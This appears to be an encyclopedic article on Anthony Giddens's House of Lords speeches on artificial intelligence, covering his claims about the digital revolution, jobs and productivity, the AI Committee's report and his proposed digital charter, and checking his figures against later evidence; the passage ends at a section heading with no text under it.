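# Anthony Giddens's House of Lords speeches on artificial intelligence and the digital revolution

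## Who Giddens is and what he means by the digital revolution

Anthony Giddens, born in London in 1938, is an English sociologist and a Labour member of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. Academics know him best for structuration theory, an account of how social structures and the actions of individuals produce one another. Outside universities, he is better known for *The Third Way* (1998), a book closely tied to Tony Blair's politics. He is a former director of the London School of Economics (LSE) and, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Lord Giddens* page, entered the Lords on 29 June 2004. He is a life peer, which means he is a member for life but his title cannot be inherited. Between January 2014 and July 2023, he argued in the chamber that the internet, robotics and very large computing power together make up a "digital revolution" that is moving faster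 than the Industrial Revolution did.

Giddens also sat on two House of Lords select committees, groups of peers who take evidence on a subject and publish a report with recommendations. UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career* page lists him on the Digital Skills Committee from June 2014 to February 2015 and the Artificial Intelligence Committee from June 2017 to March 2018. The second committee's report, *AI in the UK* (April 2018), gives the committee's remit as considering the "economic, ethical and social implications" of advances in AI. In an essay that year, Giddens proposed a digital charter, a "Magna Carta" of principles to bind technology companies and AI.

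### The speeches

Hansard is the official record of what members say in Parliament, and the form of each debate helps explain what Giddens said in it. He spoke most often in take-note debates, where a peer moves that the House take note of a subject or a report, others speak in turn, and a minister replies, without the House making a decision. Clement-Jones (2018) moved such a motion on the AI Committee's work in *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)*, and Giddens spoke far down the speakers' list in the *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018). He had already taken part in the *25th Anniversary of the World Wide Web Debate* (2014), the *Digital Understanding Debate* (2017) and the *Future of Work Debate* (2017).

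In a Question for Short Debate, a peer puts a question to the government and a few others speak before the minister answers. The House of Lords (2016) held one on 13 April, on a report about technology and jobs by the consultancy Deloitte. The House of Lords (2020) held another on 12 February, about algorithms in the public sector. There Giddens (2020), in *Algorithms*, asked how anyone can hold opaque systems to account. The remaining occasions were the *Queen's Speech Debate* (2015) on the government's programme, a question on cyberattack, an exchange on a ministerial Statement about AI (2018), the second reading (the first full debate) of the *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill* (2020), and *Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

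Giddens had little time in nearly all of these speeches. In 2014 he joked that his opening compliments had used up most of his three minutes. In the September 2017 debate, 35 speakers shared 150 minutes, and most again got three minutes each. In February 2020 St John of Bletso (2020), in *Algorithms*, was delighted to get six minutes instead of three. Three minutes is enough for a thesis and an example or two, and Giddens gives no source for many of his figures.

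| Date | Occasion | What Giddens argued or asked |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January 2014 | Web's 25th anniversary | The internet is history's greatest transformative force; online courses will remake universities |
| 3 June 2015 | Queen's Speech | Supercomputers drive the digital revolution and will transform medicine |
| 7 December 2015 | Question on cyberattack | The links between banks and the wider economy are vulnerable |
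| 13 April 2016 | Deloitte's report on jobs | Past job creation cannot settle what happens next |
| 7 September 2017 | Digital understanding | The revolution has three joined elements; digital corporations must answer to democracy |
| 12 October 2017 | Future of work | AI is the driving force and is entering the service economy |
| 26 April 2018 | Statement on AI | The government underplays AI's dangers and oversells its productivity gains |
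| 19 November 2018 | AI Committee's report | Learning machines will reshape life without reaching human-level intelligence |
| 12 February 2020 | Algorithms in the public sector | Opaque systems need accountability; facial recognition needs regulation |
| 13 March 2020 | Future generations bill | AI's path is unknown, which is a reason to plan for the long term |
| 24 July 2023 | Advanced AI | ChatGPT and its kind are without precedent; people and machines are merging |

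The table starts with his first broad claims, but he had raised the internet earlier. In January 2013, Giddens (2013) discussed it in connection with the Leveson inquiry into the press. That October, in *Internet*, Giddens (2013) asked whether the government planned to regulate the internet and said it had "a very dark side", above all for children. The minister, Lord Gardiner of Kimble, preferred self-regulation by the industry.

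The table excludes Giddens's speech of 20 June 2019 on the interests of future generations, *Policy-making* (Giddens, 2019), because he never mentioned AI in it. He listed the great global risks as climate change, nuclear war, population growth and worldwide economic crisis, "and others", and mentioned digital communication only as a reason why the world is so interconnected.

Giddens does not appear to have returned to the subject in the chamber. As of February 2026, the last spoken contribution listed for him on Parallel Parliament, a site that reproduces Hansard, was his speech of 24 July 2023. He remained a member of the House after that speech, sitting on its Environment and Climate Change Committee from January 2024 to January 2025, and TheyWorkForYou lists him as a Labour peer.

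### From the internet to AI

In a House of Lords debate in January 2014, Giddens spoke only of the internet, which he called "the greatest transformative force in history bar none". He said it had spread in 20 years, taken globalisation to a new level, and entered daily life so far that people in the street could not let go of their phones. The only parallel he accepted was writing, which took 5,000 years and stayed with elites. Martha Lane-Fox, who had opened that debate, quoted his "greatest transformative force" line when she opened another on digital understanding in September 2017. The mood was less celebratory by then. In Doteveryone's *House of Lords does digital*, which reprints her speech, she likened the first debate to a birthday party and the second to a midlife crisis.

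Giddens had already changed his own view by June 2015, when he said that people misunderstand the digital revolution because they identify it with the internet. He had come close to doing the same seventeen months earlier. He now saw the driving force as the relationship between the internet, supercomputers and robotics, with supercomputers in the lead. As evidence he cited IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, and its Watson, which later beat two champions at *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show. Watson's win impressed him more, because chess is "a sort of mathematical enterprise" and the quiz relies on ordinary language and general knowledge.

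In September 2017 Giddens said that the digital revolution was all three elements together, not any one of them. Five weeks later, in the debate on the future of work, he again put one of them first, saying that "huge algorithmic power—AI, if you like" was driving the revolution and connected the other two. He added that the digital revolution is technology only in the sense that electricity is. He meant that it is now everywhere, so treating it as one more industry or gadget underestimates its reach.

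The phrase "digital revolution" was widely used. Workplace Insight (2015) quoted the Digital Skills Committee's report, produced while Giddens was a member, as finding that the digital revolution "is changing the labour market fundamentally", with robots that have better senses and dexterity as the example. In the chamber, Giddens focused on what drives the revolution.

Giddens's account of the digital revolution changed less between 2015 and 2017 than his terms suggest. He referred first to "supercomputers", then to "algorithmic or supercomputing power" and then to "AI", and in November 2018 he still thought AI "best defined in terms of huge algorithmic power". That definition conflates computing power, which is the number of operations a machine can perform in a given time, with what the machine achieves, which also depends on the method it uses. Lord Rees of Ludlow, the astronomer, had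 described such a difference in method in the House of Lords debate of April 2016. He said that experts had programmed IBM's chess computer, whereas the London company DeepMind had just won at the board game Go with a program that taught itself by analysing games and playing against itself.

The method behind that program is deep learning, which trains many-layered artificial neural networks on data so that they find patterns nobody programmed in. After his months on the AI Committee, Giddens called deep learning the "prime motor" of the transformation, but denied that it was a step towards general AI, meaning AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence across most tasks. Yet in July 2023 he was still describing computing power as intelligence, telling peers that the smartphone in their pockets has "much more intelligence" than the machines that took people to the moon. The difference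 matters for policy, because a revolution driven by computing power alone would mostly raise questions about hardware, but learning from data also raises the question of who holds the data.

### The argument from speed

In all these versions, Giddens claimed that nothing had ever moved as fast as the digital revolution. His favourite evidence was a comparison with the telephone, which took 75 years to reach 50 million people. In June 2015 he said that the first iPhone had appeared only in 2007 and that there were already about 3 billion smartphones. In October 2017 he repeated the telephone figure but put the number of smartphones at 2.5 billion. The number did not fall by half a billion in between, so at least one of the figures is wrong, though either would support his point. He also cited the rapid growth of companies such as Uber, which was founded in 2009 and worth $65 billion by April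 2016.

Smartphones spread very quickly, but Giddens's comparison with the telephone is loose. For the telephone he gave the time it took to reach a threshold, and for the smartphone a total after eight or ten years. He counted from the telephone's invention, but from the smartphone's arrival as a polished product, when mobile networks, the internet and a public used to carrying phones were already in place. Telephone companies had to run a wire to every building, and one line then served a whole household or office. The world's population also grew, from about 2.5 billion seventy-five years after the telephone's invention in 1876 to more than 7 billion in 2015, which made a fixed target of 50 million much easier to reach.

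How quickly people adopt a technology is different from how much it changes the world, and Giddens wavered on the second. In June 2015 he thought this was probably the greatest period of technological innovation in human history, including the Industrial Revolution. Ten months later he said that the digital revolution "has not yet transformed the world as profoundly" as the industrial one. By October 2017 he called the change "perhaps as profound". Rough numbers support his claim about speed, but none support his claim about depth. In April 2018 he gave some evidence against the bolder versions of that claim when he told the minister that the digital revolution had so far coincided with declining productivity.

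### A "high-opportunity, high-risk world"

That phrase comes from the debate of 13 March 2020 on the future generations bill, in the first weeks of the coronavirus pandemic. Giddens gave AI as one example, calling it "a huge part of our future" but saying that nobody could calculate its path. Another example was the virus, which he said had spread more globally than any previous pandemic. He added that science had become global too, and that AI was already helping to analyse the genetic make-up of viruses.

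Giddens had the idea long before he used the phrase. In his 1999 Reith Lectures for the BBC, published as *Runaway World*, he separated external risk, such as floods and bad harvests, from manufactured risk, which human knowledge itself creates and for which past experience is a poor guide. He later raised the idea in the Lords without calling it manufactured risk. In a debate on biological threats in January 2013, he pressed the minister about new global risks "of which we have no experience", and named nuclear weapons as the first of them. In June 2019 he said that such risks are too new to be assessed using the accumulated knowledge of the past. The day before the 2020 speech, in a debate on the *Green Economy*, he described a world that had "moved off the edge of history".

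If the past is no guide, neither confident optimism nor confident pessimism is justified, and Giddens mostly avoided both. In April 2016 he called the present a "don't know" world. He was less consistent about how the risks and opportunities compare. In June 2019 he said the risks were "at least as great" as the opportunities. Nine months later he said the opportunities were "at least as great as the risks", and that he had deliberately put opportunity first. He offered no new evidence for the reversal. It may have been due to the occasion, since he described the bill as an invitation to think positively.

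Giddens applied the same outlook to a specific danger on 7 December 2015, when he asked how vulnerable the country was to organised cyberattack. Lord Bridges of Headley, for the government, replied that it had spent £860 million on cybersecurity since 2011 and planned to almost double its investment over five years. Giddens, citing the Bank of England, said that the large banks were fairly well protected but the connections between banks and the rest of the economy were not, and that most money now exists only electronically. Bridges listed several rehearsals, including a joint exercise with the United States the month before, and said that regulators would make cyber-resilience testing routine. These measures concerned the financial sector itself, and Bridges said little about its connections to the rest of the economy, which Giddens had asked about.

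### "Back to the future"

Giddens twice recommended going "back to the future" to counter the pull of new technology. In January 2014 he used the phrase to mean that older and simpler solutions often return. He said people had once seen the car as the instrument of the future but were now going back to cycling and walking, and he waved his paper notes at the House to make the point. Earlier in the same speech he had used a sociologists' term, the "compulsion of proximity", for the need to be with other people. He used it to explain why peers were debating in a chamber and not online, and why campus universities would survive.

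By September 2017 Giddens had combined the two ideas. He now used "back to the future" to mean preserving direct human contact and sometimes restoring it, for instance where a caller gets an automated voice. He also called for intelligence augmentation (IA), the design of machines to extend what people can do instead of replacing them.

The bicycle does not really support the later version of the principle. Cycling came back because it suits crowded cities and healthy people, and it does not bring people closer together. Automated telephone lines exist because they save wages, and Giddens did not say who should pay for people to answer the calls again, or whether a law should require it. The principle is still clearer than it looks. In 2015 he praised video links that let distant relatives be present at a deathbed, so his test was whether people end up in touch with one another, and the age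 of the tool hardly mattered.

### Three early claims

In 2014 Giddens predicted that massive open online courses (MOOCs), which Harvard, MIT and Stanford were then taking up, would "probably transform universities as fundamentally as Amazon has transformed the book trade". He had reason for caution, because he recalled that when he ran the LSE, everyone there expected the future of universities to be online, and the consortia they built with American universities "did not really work". He also said that the campus would survive, which weakens the comparison, since Amazon took customers away from bookshops. If campuses keep their students, his prediction becomes the much milder one that universities will add online teaching to what they already do. His last speech, in July 2023, is slight evidence for this milder reading. He described universities struggling to tell whether students had written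 their own work, now that ChatGPT could write it for them, and did not mention online courses.

The claim about patients came from *The Patient Will See You Now*, a book by the American heart specialist Eric Topol, who foresaw digital tools shifting power from doctors to patients. "This is not the future but the present", Giddens said of it in June 2015, but by April 2016 he had moved it to "the near future". He pointed to self-monitoring and the mass of medical information online, and both do leave patients better informed. But he had begun by complaining of a wait of five or six hours in an emergency department, which depends on staff and beds that phones cannot provide. The firmest forecast in the speech was Topol's, that hospitals will eventually disappear. Giddens thought this was not a stupid idea and placed it "down the line", but he gave no date by which it could be proved false.

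His Danish example is the most exact of the three and the hardest to believe. He said in 2015 that over half of deaths in Denmark used to occur in hospital, but that thanks to remote monitoring and video conferencing, 90% of people now died at home in the company of loved ones. He named no source. Taken literally, the figure means that only one death in ten happens in a hospital or hospice, in an accident, or alone, or in a nursing home if that doesn't count as home. Remote monitoring can help a family care for someone with a long illness, but it doesn't help a patient who dies in surgery or within hours of a stroke. The figure might describe the patients of a single home-care scheme, or the share of people who say they would like to die at home. It would need support from Danish mortality records before anyone could responsibly repeat it as a statement about all deaths in Denmark.

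## Whether AI will leave enough work for people

Giddens raised the question of jobs as a member of the Digital Skills Committee before he made speeches about it. On 22 July 2014, he asked the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom whether supercomputers would "knock out a whole range of jobs in the labour force". Bostrom said yes, though he expected new jobs to appear as old ones went, perhaps faster than usual (Select Committee on Digital Skills, 2014). Michael Gleaves, from a supercomputing centre in north-west England, gave a more hopeful example. He had visited a Mercedes engine plant in Stuttgart where only five people worked on each line. His guide told him that the company had moved the old engine builders into marketing, design and engineering, and that the site had as many workers as before. In later speeches, Giddens asked whether a whole economy could do what this one well-run company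 had done.

### From farms to offices

Giddens made the argument most fully on 12 October 2017. He said machines had already reduced farming, once Britain's dominant occupation, to just over 1% of the country's workers, and manufacturing from 40% of the labour force in 1950 to 9%. Most British people now worked in white-collar services, and AI was entering those too. Smart machines were replacing "not only brawn but brains", and he named law, accountancy, management consultancy, architecture and journalism as professions where the change had started. He warned that what had happened to manufacturing could happen across much of the rest of the economy "over the next few years".

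He then attacked the usual reassurance that new jobs must follow this wave of innovation because they followed earlier ones, calling it an "old chestnut". He said nobody knows how many new jobs will come, whether unemployment will keep growing, or whether humanity will win the "race against the machine" (the title of a 2011 book by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee).

Giddens concluded that the outcome is uncertain. He did not predict mass unemployment, although his examples all point that way. Because of this uncertainty, he thought the state should track what is happening and prepare for several futures. In April 2016 he asked for much more flexible skills training and noted that many countries were discussing a basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. In 2017 he also asked for changes to education and benefits that "follow workers, not jobs".

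That last phrase and the one about brawn and brains closely match wording in *Smart machines and the future of jobs* (Sachs, 2016), an article Giddens drew on for a statistic in the same speech. Jeffrey Sachs was writing for Americans, many of whom get health insurance through an employer and can lose it with the job. British patients keep access to the National Health Service when they lose their jobs, and Giddens did not say which British benefits he had in mind.

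The argument needs a reason why this wave should differ from earlier ones. Giddens usually gave its speed, but his point about brains is the better reason. Workers who left the farms could go to factories, and later workers could go to offices, because machines were bad at office work. If machines become good at it, it is harder to say where displaced workers would go next. Andy Haldane, then chief economist of the Bank of England, had put this more exactly two years earlier. In *Labour's share* (2015), he told trade unionists that workers had stayed ahead of machines by acquiring new skills, and that large-scale unemployment becomes more likely if they can no longer do so.

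### The great job-creating machine

Lord Borwick, a Conservative, was the first to make the case against Giddens, when he opened the debate of 13 April 2016. According to Hansard (2016), he began with Elizabeth I, who refused a patent for a knitting machine in 1589 because she thought it would make beggars of her subjects. He then cited *Technology and people*, Deloitte's study of the census since 1871 by Stewart, De and Cole, which found that technology had created more jobs than it destroyed.

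Most of Borwick's figures match the study. Agricultural labourers fell from 6.6% of the workforce of England and Wales to 0.2%, and accountants rose from about 10,000 to 216,000. But he said the caring professions had grown from 1.1% of the workforce to "almost a quarter", while the study's table gives 12.2% for 2011. The error was already in the web summary by Stewart and colleagues, which uses the same words. It may have come from the next row of the table, where jobs needing muscle power made up 23.7% of employment in 1871. Borwick's point still holds, because care work's share of employment grew elevenfold, though that is about half the growth he claimed.

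A bigger weakness is that the headline finding proves little. UK employment more than doubled over the period, but so did the population. Haldane's series is more useful because it gives employment as a share of the population. That share is about 50% now and was very similar in the early 19th century, despite two centuries of labour-saving machines. This is strong evidence that technology does not always destroy jobs on balance, but Giddens did not think it did. He doubted that the pattern would hold for another 20 or 30 years, and a longer run of the same history cannot settle that.

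Stewart and colleagues were more cautious than their title suggests. They wrote that if firms are adopting technology ever faster, society must prepare for "higher levels of technological unemployment". This is close to what Giddens said in reply to Borwick. Giddens also quoted their bolder claim, that machines seem no nearer to eliminating the need for human labour than at any time in 150 years, and answered that it might be true but nobody could know.

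Giddens also objected to the study's account of how new jobs arise. He read it as saying that machines cut costs, consumers spend what they save, and the spending creates work. He replied that "endless consumption does not seem the way forward" for a world running short of key resources. The objection only partly succeeds. Cheaper goods are one of four mechanisms in the study. Technology also creates jobs for the people who build it, increases demand for some specialists by making them more useful, and replaces labour outright. Even the spending mechanism need not use many resources. The study's examples include hairdressers, whose numbers went from one for every 1,793 people to one for every 287, and a haircut uses little besides someone's time. Giddens would have had a stronger objection if he had asked who will pay for such work, and how well. Lord Rees raised that question the same evening,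 pointing out that the fastest-growing jobs since the 1990s, such as nursing auxiliaries and teaching assistants, were socially valuable and badly paid. He said that only massive redistribution would guarantee everyone a living wage.

Baroness Neville-Rolfe, replying for the government, called the net effect of past technology "overwhelmingly positive" and cited a record employment rate of 74%. She agreed with Giddens about tracking the change, and announced more than £10 million for a data science hub and a centre for economic measurement at the Office for National Statistics.

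Eighteen months later, in a debate recorded in Hansard (2017), the Labour peer Lord Knight of Weymouth called himself an optimist who expected new work to make up for the job losses eventually. He worried about a time lag between the losses and the new work, and about not knowing where the new jobs would be. Giddens said he was "much less sanguine", but they differed mainly about the final outcome. A lag of fifteen years would take up a large part of a working life, and a government would have to prepare for it in much the same way whichever of them was right.

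The minister, Viscount Younger of Leckie, answered Giddens and the others with newer figures, saying that technology had eliminated 800,000 jobs over 15 years while 3.5 million had appeared. This matches Deloitte's estimate for 2001 to 2015, so the reassuring numbers in both debates came from the same firm. Younger added that the employment rate was 75.3%, the highest since comparable records began in 1971. Giddens had already granted that employment was high and was asking about the future.

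### Three borrowed numbers

Giddens said Haldane had calculated that 15 million UK jobs, roughly half the total, were under threat. Haldane had said "up to 15 million". Two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, had estimated the probability that each type of job would be automated over the next few decades. Bank of England staff multiplied each probability by the number of people doing that job and added the results, so a hundred jobs with a 50% probability added fifty to the total. The total measures what machines might become able to do, not whether employers would find it worthwhile to use them or how many new jobs would appear. Haldane called it a "broad brush estimate" and said that such projections "may be far too pessimistic". He also found that the risk was generally highest in the worst-paid jobs, which fits poorly with Giddens's list of professions, although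 accountants had a probability of 95%.

The second number was for the United States, where Giddens said, without naming a source, that automation had caused 85% of the job losses in manufacturing. The most likely source is *The Myth and the Reality of Manufacturing in America* (Hicks and Devaraj, 2015), which attributed 87.8% of the losses between 2000 and 2010 to productivity growth and 13.4% to trade, with rising domestic demand offsetting 1.2%. An interviewer for SupplyChainBrain later gave Hicks the figure as 85% and attributed the losses to "automation and technological change" instead of productivity. Automation is only one cause of productivity growth. Output per worker can also rise because the least efficient factories close or products improve.

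The Upjohn Institute's *Understanding the Decline in Manufacturing Employment* describes research by Susan Houseman, who found that one industry, computers and electronics, was inflating the figures for the whole sector. Statisticians count product improvements, such as a faster chip, as more output, so measured productivity rises sharply even if the factory needs just as many people to make each chip. She also noted that American factories had too few robots to explain more than a tiny share of the job losses. The Economic Policy Institute blames growing trade deficits for 3.6 million lost manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, while CSIS's *Do Not Blame Trade for the Decline in Manufacturing Jobs* still holds that productivity was the main cause, so the 85% figure remains in dispute. The dispute also affects Giddens's British example. Stewart and colleagues give almost the same fall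 in manufacturing as he did, from 38% of the workforce in 1948 to 8% in 2012, and attribute part of it to production moving to cheaper countries.

Giddens used the third number, from Sachs, to show "the retreat of work from life". On an average day, 42.1% of Americans aged 15 and over worked, for an average of 7 hours 34 minutes. That averages to 3 hours 11 minutes for each person in the age group (454 minutes × 0.421 = 191 minutes). The arithmetic is right, but Giddens gave a figure for only one date, and showing a retreat requires figures for at least two.

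The figure is also less dramatic than it sounds, because an average day includes Saturdays and Sundays, and the population includes schoolchildren of 15 and pensioners of 90. Someone with a five-day week works on 71% of days, so one would expect a figure of 42.1% if about 59% of people had jobs. An ageing population would lower the average even if machines replaced no workers.

Sachs did compare work over time, but Giddens left the comparison out. Working weeks in America fell from 70 hours in 1870 to 35, schooling lengthened from about six years to 17, and most workers could expect a decade or more of retirement. Sachs counted much of this as a gain. Giddens asked the minister for British figures and got none, but Haldane had already published some. Over a century, the average week had fallen from 50 hours to about 30, while the share of people in work held steady. Work in Britain has therefore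 declined mostly through shorter hours, which is not the threat Giddens described.

### Productivity and the airline

On 26 April 2018 Giddens said he was "deeply sceptical" of what he took to be a claim in a government Statement that AI would inevitably raise productivity. Lord Ashton of Hyde replied that the Statement had referred only to potential, and gave the example of the airline KLM, which had doubled the number of text-based customer inquiries it handled in a year while adding 6% more agents. That works out to about 89% more inquiries per agent (2 ÷ 1.06 ≈ 1.89).

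That is a large gain in one task at one company. Some of those customers may previously have telephoned, in which case the airline did not handle twice as much business. The figure also doesn't account for the cost of the software or the difficulty of the inquiries. National productivity depends on how many firms do the same, how much of their work is similar, and what the workers they no longer need do next. If those workers move to less productive jobs, the national gain may be much smaller than the company's.

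Giddens, too, was imprecise when he spoke of "declining" productivity. Haldane had described British productivity in 2015 as having "flat-lined" for six years, compared with average growth of 1.1% a year since 1750. Lord Haskel said it fell in the last quarter of 2015, but over those six years productivity stalled rather than collapsed. A stall does not prove that a technology is useless. Stewart and colleagues date electricity's big effect on American productivity to the 1920s, 40 years after Edison's experiments. Bostrom had given the 2014 committee another reason for doubt when he said that many online services are free, so GDP leaves out much of their value.

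Giddens's scepticism is also hard to reconcile with his fears about jobs. If machines replace a large share of workers and output does not fall, output per worker has to rise. Flat productivity is therefore evidence that machines were not yet replacing many people. He could have answered that the displacement was still to come, or that displaced workers were moving into poor jobs and lowering average productivity, as Haldane thought some had. He made neither argument in the chamber.

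### The evidence of 2026

Giddens (2020) returned to the subject of jobs in *Social Mobility Debate* on 29 January 2020. He said that white-collar and professional jobs were "next in line", that AI was already transforming law and medicine, and that the consequences for the younger generation were "happening in the here and now". He spoke nearly three years before ChatGPT was released, and there is now enough data to test his claims, at least in part.

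The best evidence comes from American payrolls. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), whose first author also co-wrote *Race Against the Machine*, used records from the payroll company ADP, covering millions of workers up to June 2026. It compared occupations by how much of their work AI can do, and found no widespread job losses. According to GPA's *[US] Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment* (2026), American employment has grown by around 6% since late 2022, and employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has grown too.

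Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception, as their employment in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be had it kept pace with that of young people in less exposed ones. The figure measures the gap between the two groups, so employment in the exposed group need not have fallen by 19%. If both groups had started at 100 and the less exposed group had grown to 110, the exposed group would stand at about 89. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. In the November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had put the relative decline at 16%, after allowing for shocks to particular firms. The changes were concentrated where AI automates work instead of assisting the worker, and they remained when the researchers excluded technology companies. These checks make AI a more plausible cause, though they can't rule out everything else that changed after 2022.

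The European Central Bank's *AI and the US Labour Market* also finds only a small effect on total employment so far, but growing evidence of harm to junior workers in occupations highly exposed to AI. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that researchers have found a similar fall in hiring of young workers in exposed occupations in Britain, beginning in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November of that year, so any earlier fall probably had another cause.

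On productivity, there are more examples like KLM than there were in 2018. Genre and Parpais (2026) report a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms. Two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, and 31% of the users, or about one firm in five overall, said they had already seen productivity gains. The firms expect larger gains over the next three years and a moderately negative effect on employment. In a euro-area survey, however, Banque de France (2026) found that heavier users of AI in manufacturing and services tended to expect their workforces to grow faster. But growing firms may simply be more willing to buy new tools, and they may take business from other firms, which then shrink.

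Nine years after Giddens warned about "the next few years", white-collar work has not declined as manufacturing did. His refusal to predict the total effect on jobs has held up better. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that empirical studies still cannot determine that effect, because too little time has passed and firms' adoption remains modest. This gives Giddens some support, but only limited support, because "we just do not know" is a hard claim to get wrong. He made a riskier claim at the end of his 2017 speech, when he worried that students were incurring huge debts "for jobs that simply might not exist down the line". The American payroll data give that worry its best support so far, since the gap is among people around the age when graduates look for their first jobs.

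## Digital companies, personal data and the proposed charter

Giddens was one of thirteen peers on the AI Committee, chaired by the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones. According to Clement-Jones in Hansard (2018), they worked for nine months, considered about 225 written submissions, held 22 sessions of oral evidence and had a lesson on training neural networks. In their 74 recommendations, they wanted existing regulators to deal with AI in their own fields and did not propose a new regulator or a general law on AI. They also wanted companies and public bodies to sign up to a shared "AI code" built on five principles. Within weeks of the report's publication, Giddens was calling these principles a Magna Carta.

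### From a code to a charter

Giddens's essay *A Magna Carta for the digital age* appeared in The WorldPost, a joint venture of The Washington Post and the Berggruen Institute, a think tank. The essay has no printed date, but it dates from late April or early May 2018. Gardels introduced it in a round-up, *Artificial intelligence will sharpen the East-West divide*, when the Lords had "just released" their report, which came out on 16 April. In the same round-up, Gardels discussed the halt to North Korea's nuclear programme, which Kim Jong Un announced around 20 April.

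| Subject | The committee's principle | Giddens's version |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | AI should serve the common good and benefit humanity | AI should serve the common good |
| Intelligibility and fairness | AI should operate on both | The same, but he explains it as users easily understanding how others will use their data |
| Privacy | AI should not diminish the data rights or privacy of individuals, families or communities | AI should respect rights to privacy |
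| Education | All citizens have a right to education that lets them flourish alongside AI | Teaching needs far-reaching reform, covering digital skills and a critical perspective online |
| Power over people | AI should never have autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings | The same |

The most important change, in the second row, is to intelligibility, which for the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence was mainly about decisions. Suppose a bank's software refuses someone a mortgage. Under Giddens's version, the bank must tell the customer clearly what it does with their data, whereas under the committee's it must explain the refusal, which is harder and usually matters more to the customer.

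The committee had heard a stricter view. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Corrected oral evidence* (2017) records Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, saying on 17 October that it should "always" be possible to find out why an AI made a particular decision. He accepted that this would rule out deep learning systems. Giddens had asked him what intelligence is, and argued that being human requires knowing what things mean, which requires acting in the world and belonging to a society. Giddens thought this would never apply to machines. He cited the philosopher John Searle, who held that a computer could handle Chinese without knowing the meaning of a single word. Winfield recognised the argument, but the chairman moved the discussion on before he could reply.

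The committee took a position between Winfield's and the industry's. It accepted that full technical transparency might be impossible for some systems, but said nobody should deploy a system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless it can give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, even if that meant delaying some uses of deep neural networks. The UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018) resisted this on the grounds that too much emphasis on transparency could deter development. The health department feared losing diagnostic tools that depend on deep learning. It preferred partial explanations, such as the weight a system gives to each input, or counterfactuals, which tell a patient what would have had to be different for the result to change.

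Giddens also made some of the committee's proposals sound bolder. He wrote that it had called for "radical intervention to help break down digital corporations' data monopoly". The committee had asked the government and the Competition and Markets Authority only to review how big technology companies use data and might monopolise it, though such a review could lead to intervention. Giddens also described the global summit it proposed for London by the end of 2019 as a summit of political leaders, whereas the committee wanted governments, industry, academics and civil society to take part on as equal a footing as possible.

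Giddens's views were closer to the report's on the subject of data trusts. These give each party defined rights and responsibilities over shared data. The committee had noted that, under the government's plans, people whose data went into a trust would have no say in how the trust was run. It suggested regular consultation or personal data representatives, and Giddens asked for "direct citizen representation and consultation".

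The biggest change Giddens made in his essay was to make the scheme sound much more binding than the committee had proposed. The committee's code would have had no statutory basis, "at least initially", and organisations would have chosen whether to join. Giddens began the essay with kings abusing their power, called the big technology companies "the new kings", and said a charter was needed to govern them.

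Others had already made the comparison with 1215. Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor, called for an internet bill of rights in a March 2014 article and named both governments and corporations as threats. Transcend's *An Online Magna Carta* (2014) reprints the article. Groth, Nitzberg and Esposito made a similar proposal in 2017 in *A Magna Carta for inclusivity and fairness in the global AI Economy*. Their version, which the World Economic Forum's *To live in harmony with AI* also carries, casts "the intelligent machine" as the new ruler. Giddens's choice for the king's role is better, because a machine cannot be taken to court.

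Giddens did not use the phrase in his speeches of September 2017, November 2018 or February 2020, or in his question of April 2018. His Labour colleague Lord Stevenson of Balmacara used it in the first of those debates, pointing to the effigies of the Magna Carta barons around the chamber after Martha Lane-Fox had suggested a digital charter (Hansard, 2017). In January 2018 the government published its own Digital Charter, a programme of work on norms for the online world. The committee thought this might become the code it wanted, but was sceptical because an earlier government framework on data ethics had made little progress since 2016.

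### "Brought to heel"

On 7 September 2017, before the committee heard its first witnesses, Giddens said that "our lives have been invaded" and that the huge digital corporations must quickly be made to answer to democratic processes. Lord Ashton of Hyde, replying for the government, mentioned Giddens by name and said the planned Digital Charter would set out how businesses, including those corporations, should act. Ministers would spend the coming months building consensus with businesses, academics, charities and the public, he said. He also promised a body on the ethics of data use, which became the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

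By 19 November 2018 Giddens wanted the large digital corporations "brought to heel" and control over personal data returned to citizens. He credited the point to Clement-Jones, who had said more mildly that afternoon that companies with vast quantities of data must not become "overly powerful". Giddens also asked how far the new public bodies had progressed and whether the government planned any national intervention against fake news, which he said was leading to a crisis of democracy in many countries.

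Lord Henley, the minister, did not answer the question about fake news. The UK Government had said in June that it was researching the scale and effects of disinformation, and it had responded to the worry about data monopolies by listing the CMA's powers and announcing that the CMA was building a team of data scientists. Henley said the AI Council had a chair, the consultation on the Centre had closed, and the Centre would publish a strategy the following spring. He gave the government "five or six out of 10" for its response to the committee. Lord Stevenson was more critical, and said there were very few examples of action to deliver the principles that ministers claimed to accept.

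Henley also warned against regulating too early, citing the old rule that a man with a red flag must walk in front of a motor car. The example supports the warning less than it seems to, because Parliament replaced that bad rule with better ones. It dropped the flag in the 1890s, and in 1903 it required drivers to have licences and cars to carry registration numbers. Giddens was asking for roughly this kind of change.

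DeepMind, which Google owned, was a good test of whether companies keep voluntary promises. Giddens ended his speech in the same debate by quoting DeepMind on its responsibility for the "ethical and social impact" of its work, and said that peers must hold it to this. Lord Hollick, another committee member, had already told the House that Google had absorbed DeepMind's healthcare business the week before, although the committee had heard on its visit to DeepMind that Google had promised to keep the business there. DeepMind was also closing the independent panel that reviewed its health work. The strongest check on that business had come from the Information Commissioner, who found that a London hospital trust's deal to share 1.6 million patient records with DeepMind had broken data protection law.

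### Opaque systems and the speech of February 2020

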